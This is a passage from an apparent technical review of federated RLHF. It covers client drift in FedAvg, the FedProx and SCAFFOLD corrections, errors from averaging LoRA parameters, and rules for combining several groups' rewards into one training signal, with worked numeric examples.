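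- **Overlap between clients.** They assume that the products of different clients' updates average to zero. This holds for random noise but not for the updates themselves. If all K clients are identical and there is no noise, their average update is as large as a single client's, so dividing G² by K has no justification.

The theorem is therefore weak support for using FedRLHF with groups that disagree.

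### The two FedRLHF experiments

Fan and colleagues first tested their method with ten users of the film site MovieLens as clients. The model predicted whether a user would give a film at least four stars. A program simulated the feedback by adding noise to the user's real rating and reporting whether the prediction was too high, too low or about right. It also compared pairs of films. Over five rounds, average accuracy rose from 62.9% to 77.7%.

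In the last round, the rank correlation between predicted and real preferences ranged from 0.06 for one user to 0.61 for another, so the model had learned almost nothing about how the first user ranks films. Fan and colleagues describe the global accuracy as a weighted average of the clients' accuracies, but the figure they report is higher than the 75.3% they give for the best client in the last round. An average cannot exceed its highest value, so either the two figures come from different calculations or one of them is wrong.

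The model in this test receives the user's identity as an input, so users with opposite tastes do not really conflict. It can predict that one person will like a film and another will dislike it. A language model that treats all users alike cannot make different predictions for each person.

The other experiment is closer to RLHF. Five clients, each representing a review website, held about 10,000 film reviews from IMDb and trained GPT-2 with PPO. The feedback came from a program that scores how positive a text is. The clients weighted this score between 0.1 and 0.9 and gave the remaining weight to fluency. The average reward rose from about 0.52 to 0.68 in five rounds and passed the reward of a centrally trained model after about 1,500 samples.

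Fan and colleagues ran this experiment with a single random seed, so the lead over central training could be due to chance. All five clients also rewarded positive reviews and differed only in how much weight they gave positivity relative to fluency. A harder test would include a client that prefers scathing reviews.

### Comparing answers instead of learning a baseline

PPO normally trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, so that it can tell whether an answer did better than usual. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) removes this network, which saves a lot of memory, as *Fed-GRPO* (2026) explains. The "group" in the name is a set of answers to one prompt, not a group of people. The model writes several answers, and each one's advantage is

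A = (r − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

When each client normalises its rewards locally, this removes their arbitrary zero point but also their scale. Suppose group A gives two answers rewards of 0.51 and 0.49, and group B gives them 0.10 and 0.90. After normalisation, A's advantages are +1 and −1, and B's are −1 and +1, so the two groups initially have equal and opposite effects. If the groups sent their rewards to the server instead, the averages would be 0.305 and 0.695, clearly favouring answer 2. Local GRPO thus gives a group that hardly cares about the outcome the same influence as one that cares a lot.

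*FGRPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses differences between clients by weighting them by their recent progress. Each client sends the server its LoRA parameters and average reward. The server compares that reward with the client's own recent history, divides the gain by the reward's usual fluctuation to get a progress score h, and gives the client a weight proportional to exp(h/temperature). At the paper's lowest temperature, 1.5, two clients with scores of +1 and −1 would get 79% and 21% of the weight.

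With five clients and the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, this rule reached 41.9% accuracy on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 38.6% for FedAvg. It had the highest total accuracy for all four models that Chen and colleagues tried. With the 7-billion-parameter version, however, accuracy on simple problems fell from 60.9% to 55.4%, while accuracy on hard ones rose from 32.8% to 36.8%.

The clients in these experiments differed in the difficulty or topic of their problems, and an answer earned 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise. Weighting clients by progress makes sense there, because a client that improves has probably learned something useful to the others. When groups have conflicting preferences, however, an update that helps one group can harm another. The rule would then give more weight to the group whose reward is rising and less to the group whose reward is falling. Once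 the second group's reward settled at a low level, its progress score would return to about zero, and it would regain a normal weight but receive no compensation for the loss.

### If the clients were groups

A few dozen groups could all take part in every round, which would remove the randomness of sampling five clients out of 53. Each group would also have far more data than one annotator. But how the server combines the clients would matter more. Suppose three equally large groups judge two answers, and each group has its own FedBiscuit selector.

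| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share preferring answer 1 | 90% | 40% | 40% | Average of 57%, so FedBis would label answer 1 the winner |
| Choice of the group's own selector | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 2 | Vote of 2 to 1, so FedBiscuit would label answer 2 the winner |

The FedBis result depends on the averaged selector reproducing the average share, which averaging the parameters does not guarantee. Neither label shows that the groups were divided.

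The rule that clusters must be equally large also affects minorities. If nine of twelve countries agree and three dissent, dividing them into three clusters of four could put the dissenters in a cluster with one majority country. The dissenters would then dominate that cluster's selector, but the other two selectors would outvote it on every disputed pair. If only two countries dissented, they might not even control their own cluster.

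Disagreement within a group would also remain a problem, because each client still pools its members' choices. *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (2026) distinguishes two other conflicts, one between clients and one among a single client's objectives.

To keep members' choices on their phones, the phones in each group would first have to train a group model together, which would mean running a federated system inside each client.

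### What each design asks of a client

| Design | What the client sends | Main work at the client | Does the client need the language model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Returning scores | One number per answer | Running a small preference predictor | No |
| FedBis and FedBiscuit | Selector parameters, plus losses for FedBiscuit | Training a selector, itself a language model of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters in the tests | No, only the selector |
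| FedDPO | Language-model parameters, usually LoRA | Training the language model on stored choices | Yes |
| FedRLHF | Change in language-model parameters | Generating answers, collecting feedback and training | Yes |
| FGRPO | LoRA parameters and an average reward | Generating several answers per prompt, scoring them and training | Yes |

Sending a full model update takes far more data than sending scores. A score and a parameter at ordinary precision each take four bytes. The GPT-2 model in the FedRLHF experiment has about 137 million parameters, including those that PPO adds, so one full update takes about 550 megabytes, the same as 137 million scores. LoRA reduces an update to a few megabytes for small models. When groups send scores, most of the traffic goes from the server to the groups, because the server has to send out the answers. A thousand answers of 200 words each take up a little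 over a megabyte.

Scoring needs more frequent contact, however. The server waits for the groups' scores before every policy update, and it needs the groups again whenever it trains a new policy. FedBis clients can leave once the selector is finished, so FedBis suits groups that can spare a computer for a few days but cannot keep a service running for months.

A commercial developer might choose a method based on whether it exposes the language model's weights. FedDPO and FedRLHF put a copy of the model on every client's computer, which is not a problem for an open-weight model but would expose the weights of a proprietary one. Methods that use scores or selectors can keep the weights on the server.

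Scores also give the server a record of how much each group liked each answer, which it can use to change the groups' weights during training or protect the worst-off group. Averaged parameters don't contain this record. The server could keep each group's selector separate and use it to score answers, but Wu and colleagues recommend secure aggregation, which reveals only the combined update to the server. The groups would then have to test the finished model and report how well it serves them.

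## What training on non-identical clients does to the shared model

Averaging models from different clients can produce a different model from training on all their data together. Even the best possible shared model may suit some clients badly. Federated learning research has mostly studied the averaging problem, which arises even when every client follows the procedure exactly.

### How local training shifts the average

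Take a model with a single parameter w and two clients with equal weight, whose losses are

F₁(w) = ½w² and F₂(w) = (5/2)(w − 1)²

Client 1's loss is lowest at w = 0 and client 2's at w = 1. The loss has curvature 1 for client 1 and 5 for client 2, so moving w a given distance from a client's own optimum raises the loss five times as much for client 2 as for client 1. The average loss is lowest at w = 5/6 (about 0.833), where the slopes w and 5(w − 1) cancel.

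Each local step subtracts the slope times a step size, here 0.1. This cuts client 1's distance from its own optimum by 10% and client 2's by 50%. After E steps, client 1 still has 0.9ᴱ of its starting distance to cover, and client 2 has 0.5ᴱ. FedAvg settles at the point where averaging the two copies returns the value that the round started from:

w = (1 − 0.5ᴱ) / [(1 − 0.9ᴱ) + (1 − 0.5ᴱ)]

| Local steps per round | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
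| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where FedAvg settles | 0.833 | 0.798 | 0.703 | 0.605 | 0.501 |

FedAvg converges to the true optimum, 0.833, when each client takes one step per round, but with ten steps it moves away from the optimum even if it starts there. Those ten steps take client 1 from 0.833 to 0.291 and client 2 to almost 1, so their average is 0.645. Client 2 covers 97% of the distance to its own optimum in the first five steps and barely moves after that, while client 1 keeps moving. With a very large number of steps, client 1 reaches its optimum of 0 and client 2 reaches its optimum of 1, so the server's average is 0.5.

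Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) proved in *SCAFFOLD* that this client drift can slow FedAvg even when every client takes part in every round and computes its gradients exactly, as in this example. Drift could therefore slow training even in a federation of a few dozen groups that are always available.

Drift also shifts influence from one client to another. Moving from the true optimum to 0.605 lowers client 1's loss from 0.347 to 0.183 but raises client 2's from 0.069 to 0.389, and the average loss rises by 37%. If these clients were demographic groups, a technical setting would have favoured one group over the other without anyone choosing that outcome.

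Differences in the amount of local work can have a similar effect. Suppose one group has 800 records and another has 200, and each goes through its data once per round in batches of equal size. FedAvg gives them weights of 80% and 20%. But the larger group also takes four times as many steps, so with a small step size and the same slope, its copy of the model moves about four times as far. Its influence is therefore about 16 times that of the smaller group, not 4 times. *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* (2020) uses the term "surrogate objective" for the goal that such training approaches in place of the intended one. Giving every group the same number of steps would avoid counting group size twice.

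A smaller step size reduces drift. In *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved that FedAvg reaches the true optimum for losses that curve upwards everywhere, provided the step size shrinks during training. The error after T steps is then proportional to 1/T. They also constructed a problem in which FedAvg with any fixed step size η ends up at least on the order of (E − 1)η away from the optimum. In the two-client example with ten local steps, FedAvg likewise settles short of the optimum, at 0.605 for a step size of 0.1, 0.808 for 0.01 and 0.831 for 0.001, so the error falls roughly tenfold each time.

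Training on non-identical clients is slower, which offsets part of the reduction in communication that local steps were meant to bring. According to the theory, the number of rounds needed should first fall and then rise as clients take more local steps. Li, Yang and colleagues observed this pattern on unevenly divided data but not on handwritten digits divided evenly among 100 clients, and they could not explain the exception.

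### The first measurements

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, showed how much an extreme division of the data can reduce accuracy. They divided three datasets, each with ten classes, among ten clients and trained small neural networks with FedAvg. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with central training.

| Task | Two classes per client | One class per client |
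| --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.8 | 11.3 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 15.6 | 51.3 |
| Spoken keywords | 15.1 | 54.5 |

A client's skew is the sum of the absolute differences between its class shares and the overall shares. With ten equally common classes, a client that has only one of them scores 1.8, the maximum. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 81.0% with no skew, 78.2% at a skew of 1.08, 69.1% at 1.62 and 44.0% at 1.8, so most of the loss came between 1.62 and 1.8.

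Zhao and colleagues raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 30 points by giving every client the same small set of examples, equal to 5% of the data. This remedy suits photographs better than preferences, because a shared picture of a cat helps every client, while a shared set of choices would mix other people's preferences into a group's own data.

Hsieh, Phanishayee and colleagues (2019), in *The Non-IID Data Quagmire of Decentralized Machine Learning*, tested three algorithms, including FedAvg, on four image networks. When CIFAR-10 was divided among five clients so that each held two classes, accuracy fell by 3 to 74 points. They also ran a more realistic test, similar to training with countries as clients. They collected 736,005 pictures of 41 kinds of mammal from the photo site Flickr and made each continent a client. The clients' data differed greatly, with 92% of kangaroo pictures coming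 from Oceania and 72% of zebra pictures from Africa, after adjustment for the number of pictures from each continent.

FedAvg scored only 3.2 points lower on these clients than on a random division of the same pictures, and 5.5 points lower when the clients were parts of continents. Real geography did much less harm than the artificial divisions, partly because most animals appeared in every client's data. People on every continent agree on which animal a picture shows, so the experiment tests the effect of different data but not of different opinions.

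Some of the damage in these experiments came from batch normalisation, a component of many image networks that rescales signals using averages over the current batch of examples. When clients have different data, their averages differ. One network with this component lost 39 points even when the clients exchanged updates after every step. Language models normally use layer normalisation or a similar method, which treats each input separately, so this problem should not affect them.

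Kim (2026), in *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models*, found that fitting a model more closely to a client's own classes can also make it forget classes that the client does not have. Kim reduced the forgetting by training each client's model to keep its internal representations close to those of the shared model.

### Two corrections for drift

FedProx, which Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, penalises a client for moving away from the shared model. Each client minimises

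Fₖ(w) + (μ/2) · ‖w − wₜ‖²

where wₜ is the model that the server sent out and μ is the strength of the penalty. A local step becomes

w ← w − η · [∇Fₖ(w) + μ(w − wₜ)]

The second term in the brackets grows as the client's copy moves away from the shared model, and pulls it back. In the two-client example with ten local steps, FedProx settles at 0.651 with μ = 1 and at 0.735 with μ = 4, compared with 0.605 for FedAvg. Much like a smaller step size, the stronger pull reduces drift but slows training. With μ = 4, each round closes 38% of the distance to the final value, compared with 83% for FedAvg.

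Li, Sahu and colleagues report that FedProx raised accuracy by an average of 22 percentage points over FedAvg in highly heterogeneous settings. The penalty may not account for all of this gain, because FedProx also accepts unfinished work from slow devices, which FedAvg implementations commonly discard. A few institutions with reliable computers would gain little from that feature. *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* concludes, however, that in theory FedProx converges no faster than FedAvg even with the best penalty, and Karimireddy and colleagues also found no theoretical advantage.

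SCAFFOLD corrects the direction of each step. A client's update is

y ← y − η · (gᵢ(y) − cᵢ + c)

Here y is the client's copy of the model, gᵢ(y) is its gradient, cᵢ is an estimate of the client's usual gradient, and c is the average of these estimates across clients. Subtracting cᵢ and adding c replaces the client's particular pull on the model with the average pull. In the version Karimireddy and colleagues used in their experiments, the client sets cᵢ to its average gradient over the round, which it can calculate from how far its copy moved.

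At the true optimum of the example, client 1's slope is +0.833 and client 2's is −0.833, so c is 0. When each client subtracts its own slope, the result is 0, so neither client moves, however many local steps it takes. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) describes the general case, in which every client converges towards the same optimum under the ideal correction.

The corrections double the number of values each client sends, and each client has to store its cᵢ between rounds. Demographic groups could easily do this, but a phone that takes part only once could not.

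Karimireddy and colleagues compared the methods on handwritten characters divided among 100 clients. In one test, they sorted all the data by character, so each client had very few different characters. In the other, they spread 10% of the data evenly across clients and sorted the rest. The table shows how many rounds a simple classifier needed to reach 50% accuracy.

| Passes through local data per round | FedAvg, all sorted | SCAFFOLD, all sorted | FedAvg, 10% spread evenly | SCAFFOLD, 10% spread evenly |
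| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 258 | 77 | 74 | 62 |
| 5 | 428 | 152 | 34 | 20 |
| 10 | 711 | 286 | 25 | 16 |
| 20 | over 1,000 | 266 | 18 | 11 |

FedProx needed more than 1,000 rounds in every test on fully sorted data, though its penalty was fixed at one value and not tuned. On sorted data, extra local training made FedAvg slower, as the two-client example predicts. With a little common data, extra local training helped both methods. SCAFFOLD's advantage also shrank when the model was a small neural network trained on the sorted data. Its best accuracy was 80.1%, compared with 78.7% for FedAvg.

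### Why plain averaging often works anyway

On realistic federated tasks, FedAvg and SCAFFOLD often perform about equally well. Wang, Das and colleagues (2022), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data*, argue that earlier theory was too pessimistic because it measured heterogeneity by how much clients' gradients differ. Large gradient differences need not cause drift. If both clients in the example had a curvature of 3, the shared optimum would be 0.5, and FedAvg would settle there with any number of local steps. It would also reach the shared optimum if the clients' own optima were a thousand units apart.

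Wang and colleagues propose measuring the average drift at the optimum. Every client trains for one round starting from the true optimum, and the drift is the distance the average model moves, divided by the product of the step size and the number of steps. In the two-client example with ten steps, it is 0.188. On handwritten characters and on next-word prediction with text from the programming forum Stack Overflow, they found values close to zero because the clients' individual movements largely cancelled out.

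There are two reasons for caution with demographic groups. First, drift cancels best across many clients. In the simple model that Wang and colleagues analyse, the average drift approaches zero as the number of clients grows, so it may not cancel as fully across eight groups as across thousands of forum users. Second, the model assumes that all clients would label the same input in the same way, which is false when their preferences conflict. For tasks where the average drift is very large, Wang and colleagues suggest considering a separate model for each client instead of a better method for training a shared one.

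Another reason for optimism is that RLHF starts from a pretrained language model. *Where to Begin?* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared random and pretrained starting points on two image tasks and two language tasks, using 15 variants of federated training. Pretraining considerably narrowed the gap in accuracy between identical and non-identical clients. In a test on photographs, it also let clients do more local training without harming the final model. With a pretrained start, using an adaptive optimiser on the server mattered more than using any method designed for non-identical clients.

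The updates from different clients were nearly at right angles when training started from random parameters, and much more alike when it started from pretrained ones. Pretraining also made the loss flatter at the start, reducing its largest curvature from 4,843 to 662 on CIFAR-10, from 1,310 to 647 on Reddit comments, and from 185 to 151 on Stack Overflow. Lower curvature would help explain the result. In the two-client example, dividing all curvatures by ten has the same effect as dividing the step size by ten, and FedAvg settles at 0.808 instead of 0.605. But the improvement was much smaller for the language tasks than for the photographs.

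Zhao and colleagues had earlier trained a network on CIFAR-10 and then continued with FedAvg on highly skewed clients, which lowered its accuracy. This result is compatible with the benefit of pretraining, because a pretrained start can lead to a better final model than a random one even if FedAvg moves the model away from a good solution, as it moved the single parameter from 0.833 to 0.645 in one round.

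### Language models trained across clients

Recent experiments on federated fine-tuning mostly report small drops in performance when clients' data differ. *Federated Customization of Large Models* (2026) trained models to write restaurant descriptions from structured data, using two clients, one with mostly Italian restaurants and the other with mostly French ones. Performance fell by about 3% as the share of each client's main cuisine rose from 40% to 80%. FedProx did 2% better than FedAvg at the highest skew. *FedSODA* (2025) divided data for mathematics and sentiment tasks unevenly among ten clients and reports only a slight drop for its method on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

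In one case, skew did no visible harm. The method in *FedSubMuon* (2026) scored 31.90 on an instruction-following dataset with highly uneven clients and 30.70 with more similar ones. These are averages of only two runs, so the difference may be noise. The figures from both *FedSODA* and *FedSubMuon* are for methods those papers introduce, so other methods may do worse.

Averages can hide larger losses for rare cases. *SafeLM* (2026) classified network traffic as harmless or as one of several attack types, with 50 clients. Overall accuracy fell from 98.0% with identical clients to 94.2% with very uneven ones. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell by 1.8 points for harmless traffic and by 7.3 points for bot traffic, the hardest category to recognise. If the same pattern holds for preference data, what the model learns about unusual requests would suffer first.

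None of these experiments included clients that disagreed about the right answer to the same input. The French and Italian clients, for instance, wrote about different restaurants. When Kim and colleagues gave simulated clients opposite preferences, accuracy fell to chance, so the modest losses here are weak evidence of how a shared model performs when clients' preferences conflict.

### An error from averaging LoRA parameters

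Most federated methods for language models send LoRA parameters, and averaging these introduces an error of its own. Client k's correction to the model is the product BₖAₖ. The server should average the products, but the usual procedure averages the B and A matrices separately and then multiplies the results. For two clients with equal weight, the procedure misses the average correction by

½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂) − B̄Ā = ¼(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂)

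where B̄ and Ā are the averages. Single numbers in place of matrices show how odd the result can be. If client 1 has B = 1 and A = 3, and client 2 has B = 3 and A = 1, both want a correction of 3. The server calculates 2 × 2 = 4. If client 2 instead has B = −1 and A = −3, its correction is again 3, but both averages are 0 or close to it in general: here B̄ = 0 and Ā = 0, so the correction disappears.

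Clients that start each round from the same matrices will rarely end up so far apart. But the error grows with the distance between them and, according to *CFLoRA* (2026), compounds from round to round. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error and attributes the fragility of this kind of averaging with non-identical clients to that error.

Several repairs exist:

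- **Training one matrix at a time.** The formula gives zero if all clients have the same A or the same B. *FedFit* (2026) includes phases in which clients update only one of the two parts, and corrects the error in the phases that update both.
- **Aligning the matrices first.** *FedPA-LoRA* (2026) describes an earlier method, FedRot-LoRA, that rotates each client's matrices before averaging, without changing their product. For single numbers, a rotation can only flip both signs. That would repair the example with −1 and −3 but not the one with 3 and 1, and in general the method reduces the error without removing it.
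- **Averaging the products.** This is exact, but the result no longer has the small rank r that makes LoRA cheap. *FedFit* points out that compressing it again is expensive for large models and discards information.

With only a few groups, the server might not need to compress the combined correction. Eight corrections of rank 4 combine into one of rank 32 at most. For a matrix of the size used in GPT-3, storing that correction takes about 786,000 numbers, or 0.5% of the full matrix. The server could add it to the frozen model and start the next round with fresh LoRA matrices.

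### Clients with different rewards

In reinforcement learning, clients may differ in their environments as well as their rewards. The environment determines what happens after an action, and averaging different environments can produce one that matches no client. Suppose a task has two steps, and both steps always work for one robot and never work for another. The robots' average success rate is 50%. In an averaged environment, where each step independently works half the time, the success rate would be 25%. A policy trained in that environment is therefore trained for conditions that neither robot faces.

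Language models mostly avoid this difficulty because adding a word changes the text in the same way for every client. Conversations over several turns are an exception, since people in different groups may reply differently.

Differences in reward are simpler, and the gap that remains has an exact formula. Write Jₖ(π) for client k's RLHF objective, its expected reward rₖ minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀. If all clients have equal weight and the same prompts, averaging their objectives gives

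(1/K) Σₖ Jₖ(π) = E[r̄(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r̄ is the average reward. This is the ordinary objective with r̄ in place of a single client's reward, so the best shared policy π̄ is the one that central training on the average reward would find. Let πₖ be the best policy for client k alone. Substituting the known formula for πₖ into client k's objective shows what that client loses by sharing:

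Jₖ(πₖ) − Jₖ(π̄) = β · KL(π̄ ‖ πₖ)

For example, let β = 1 and let the starting policy give two answers equal probability. Group A's reward is 1 for the first answer and 0 for the second, and group B's rewards are the reverse. The best policy for A chooses the first answer 73% of the time. Averaged across the groups, both answers have the same reward, so the shared policy stays at 50%, and each group's objective is 0.12 lower than under its own best policy.

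The loss from using a shared policy also has an upper limit. If a client's reward never differs from the average by more than ε, replacing one with the other changes the value of any policy by at most ε. The client therefore loses at most 2ε by using the best shared policy instead of its own best policy. Neither result depends on how the clients train, so more rounds cannot reduce the gap. Fan and colleagues' FedRLHF theorem has no term for this gap because it compares the shared policy only with the best policy for the average reward.

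### What carries over to conflicting preferences

Correcting drift removes an optimisation error but does not resolve the disagreement between clients. In the two-client example, SCAFFOLD returns the model to 0.833, but client 1's optimum is still 0. Client 1's loss at the corrected solution is 0.347, higher than the 0.183 it had when drift pulled the model toward 0.

Li, Yang and colleagues use a quantity that measures the disagreement separately:

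Γ = F* − Σₖ pₖFₖ*

F* is the lowest average loss that one shared model can reach, Fₖ* is the lowest loss that client k could reach alone, and pₖ is client k's weight. In the example, Γ is 0.208. For two equally large groups that unanimously choose opposite answers from the same pair, Γ is log 2, or 0.693, which is the loss from guessing. Their theorem shows that FedAvg with a shrinking step size can reach F*. An average loss below F* requires more than one model, or a model that receives the group as an input.

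Drift and disagreement do not have to occur together. Two clients with equal curvature can have distant optima without any drift. When they do occur together, drift can decide who wins. Take the three equal groups from the earlier example, of whom 99%, 25% and 25% prefer answer 1. Suppose they train a reward model with one parameter, d, the reward of answer 1 minus that of answer 2. Each group's loss has the slope σ(d) − p, where p is the share of its members who prefer answer 1. With a step size of 1, FedAvg settles at these values:

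| Local steps per round | Reward difference d | Predicted preference for answer 1 | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.01 | 49.7% | Answer 2 |
| 10 | +0.08 | 52.1% | Answer 1 |
| No limit | +0.80 | 69% | Answer 1 |

With one local step, FedAvg pools everyone's choices, while with unlimited steps each group reaches its own reward difference and the server averages the rewards. Any number of steps in between gives a mixture of the two that nobody has chosen. SCAFFOLD would restore the pooled result, which is correct only in the sense that it minimises the average loss. A developer who wants the average of the groups' rewards should calculate it directly instead of relying on the number of local steps.

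When groups return only scores, the server alone trains the policy, so the policy has no client drift. The predictor behind the scores can still drift if the groups train it with FedAvg, as they do in *PluralLLM*. One predictor can fit groups that disagree because it receives some of each group's answers as input, but the groups' losses may differ in curvature, which can cause drift. Any drift in the *PluralLLM* experiment was probably small, since the federated predictor did about as well as a centrally trained one.

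## Combining the groups' rewards into one

When groups score the server's answers, each answer receives a reward from every group, but PPO can use only a single number. The aggregation rule therefore determines what the policy learns when an answer suits one group but not another.

### What the simple rules favour

The simplest rules take the average, minimum or maximum of the groups' rewards. In the earlier scoring example, group A favours the first of four options and group B the second, and their predicted shares are 0.167 apart on the scale of the Wasserstein reward. The policy's distances from A and B always add up to at least 0.167, so the average of the two rewards cannot exceed 0.917.

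| Policy's answer | Reward from A | Reward from B | Average | Minimum | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's shares | 1 | 0.833 | 0.917 | 0.833 | 1 |
| Halfway between A and B | 0.917 | 0.917 | 0.917 | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| B's shares | 0.833 | 1 | 0.917 | 0.833 | 1 |

The average rule gives all of these answers the same reward. The minimum rule gives the highest reward to the answer halfway between the groups, and the maximum rule gives it to an answer that matches either group's own shares.

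Here the halfway answer treats the groups alike, and no other answer has a higher average reward. If a third group, C, has the same opinions as A, copying A's shares earns an average of 0.944, while the halfway answer still earns 0.917. Maximizing the average then means matching A and C exactly, with no adjustment towards B. This happens because the number with the smallest total absolute difference from a set of numbers is their median, so averaging Wasserstein rewards steers the policy to the median of the groups' running totals. When a majority of groups agree, that median matches their shares exactly. Averaging Jensen–Shannon rewards favours the majority less strongly, since a small step from A's shares towards B's barely lowers the reward for A and C and noticeably raises it for B.

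The minimum rule protects B but ignores every reward except the lowest. If one group gets 0.4 from every available answer, the rule gives the same score to (0.9, 0.9, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.4), although the first is much better for two of the groups. The rule is also sensitive to the noise that the predictor's random samples add to the group rewards. Suppose eight groups are equally satisfied and each reward has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of the eight rewards is then about 0.07 below the true value on average, and which group it belongs to is random. With 50 groups, the shortfall is about 0.11.

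### A family of rules with one setting

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, place all three rules in one family:

Agg_α(r) = (1/α) · log[ (1/N) Σᵢ exp(α · rᵢ) ]

Here rᵢ is the reward from group i, N is the number of groups, and α is a constant that the developer chooses. The formula becomes the plain average at α = 0, approaches the minimum as α falls towards minus infinity, and approaches the maximum as α rises towards infinity.

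One answer might earn rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 from three groups, while another earns 0.6 from each. The second answer's combined reward is 0.6 for any value of α.

| α | −∞ | −10 | −5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | ∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score of the uneven answer | 0.400 | 0.507 | 0.580 | 0.676 | 0.700 | 0.722 | 0.822 | 0.900 |

The even answer wins only when α is below about −4. When rewards are between 0 and 1, setting α to −1 or 1 gives nearly the same result as averaging them.

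The family is based on six axioms from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective choice. An answer must become better if one group's reward rises and the others stay the same (monotonicity). The names of the groups must not matter (symmetry), and small changes in reward must not cause jumps (continuity). A group that gets the same reward from two answers must not affect the choice between them. Adding the same constant to all rewards must not change the choice. Moving some reward from a well-served group to a badly served one, without changing the total or overshooting, must be an improvement (the Pigou–Dalton principle). Park and colleagues state that only this family and formulas that rank answers the same way satisfy all six.

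That holds strictly only for negative α. At α = 0 such a transfer leaves the combined reward unchanged, and for positive α it lowers it. At α = 1, rewards of 0.9 and 0.4 give a higher combined reward than two rewards of 0.65. The minimum itself also falls short, because raising the reward of any group other than the worst-off leaves it unchanged.

The axiom about constants applies only when the same constant is added to every group's rewards. It does not cover the case where each group's reward model has its own arbitrary zero, the problem that motivates Shirali and colleagues' argument for weighted sums.

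Park and colleagues also prove a link between combining rewards and combining opinions. Suppose each group chooses answers with probabilities proportional to exp(reward), and the groups' rewards share a reference point. Then α = 1 corresponds to averaging the groups' probabilities, and α = 0 to taking their geometric mean. These are the two meanings of "the average preference" from the earlier example, in which 99% of group A and 25% of each of the other two groups prefer answer 1. The minimum rule gives answer 1 a probability of 96%, far more than either average does, because the lowest probability any group gives answer 1 is 0.25, compared with 0.01 for answer 2. Group A's near-unanimous dislike of answer 2 therefore works as a veto, even though the other two groups prefer it.

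The paper gives a bound on how well a policy can do when the rewards are only estimates, but the proof has a gap for every α other than 0. The proof relies on the largest value of a ratio with |(x − y) − (z − w)| in the denominator, where x, y, z and w are possible rewards. When x − y equals z − w, the denominator is zero but the numerator usually isn't, so the ratio has no largest value.

Park and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts with α set to −∞, −1, 0, 1 and ∞. The rewards they combined measured accuracy, coverage and coherence, not the preferences of different people. They print sample summaries for each setting but do not score them, so the experiment does not show how to choose α.

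### Where the concern for the worst-off group comes from

Federated learning had a worst-client objective before anyone applied one to language models. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, started from the problem that a server may not know which mixture of clients its model will eventually serve. They therefore minimise the loss under the least favourable mixture:

min over w of [ max over λ of Σₖ λₖ · Fₖ(w) ]

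The weights λₖ are non-negative and add up to 1. If every mixture is possible, the worst one puts all the weight on the client with the highest loss, so the server minimises that client's loss. For demographic groups, this avoids having to choose whether to weight them by records, by population or equally.

Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019) proposed a softer version, q-fair federated learning, in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*. It minimises Σₖ pₖ · Fₖ(w)^(q+1)/(q+1), where pₖ is client k's ordinary weight and Fₖ(w) is its loss. The gradient multiplies each client's ordinary weight by its loss to the power q. Take three clients with equal ordinary weights and losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With q = 0 they count equally. With q = 1 they get 20%, 30% and 50% of the weight, and with q = 4 they get 2%, 11% and 87%.

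MaxMin-RLHF brought the worst-group aim to language models. Chakraborty and colleagues take it from the egalitarian principle in social choice theory, which judges an outcome by how the worst-off fare. If nobody has recorded who belongs to which group, they first use an expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between guessing which group each choice came from and refitting the groups' reward models. Group clients make that step unnecessary. The policy then maximises

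min over groups u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Group robust preference optimisation, by Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), has the same aim but uses DPO, so it needs no reward models. It raises the weight of groups with higher losses. Srewa and colleagues explain that a companion method, IS-DPO, corrects only for differences in group size. Both MaxMin-RLHF and group robust preference optimisation keep all the data in one place.

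MaxMin-RLHF averages each group's reward first and then takes the minimum across groups. A server that takes the minimum for each answer, as in the tests by Srewa and colleagues, solves a different problem. Suppose three possible answers earn two groups rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), and ignore the KL penalty. The best policy under MaxMin-RLHF gives each of the first two answers half the time, so both groups average 0.5. Taking the minimum for each answer scores the first two answers 0 and the third 0.4, so the best policy always gives the third and both groups average only 0.4. The same happens when the groups do well on different questions. An alignment score is an average over questions, so maximizing the lower reward on each question may not give the worst-off group its highest possible score.

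### Weights that follow past scores

APPA, which stands for Adaptive Preference Pluralistic Alignment, shifts weight towards groups that have done badly over many answers. Srewa and colleagues have the server keep a history score for each group, starting at 0. For every batch of answers, the server does the following:

1. It calculates each group's weight from the history so far: α_g = exp[(1 − h_g)/0.1], divided by the sum of the same expression over all groups. This is a reversed softmax, so a lower history h_g gives a higher weight.
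2. It calculates the Fairness Index of the batch, which is 1/(1 + CoV²) for the groups' rewards on each question, averaged over the questions.
3. If the index is at least 0.99, it gives each answer the plain average of its group rewards.
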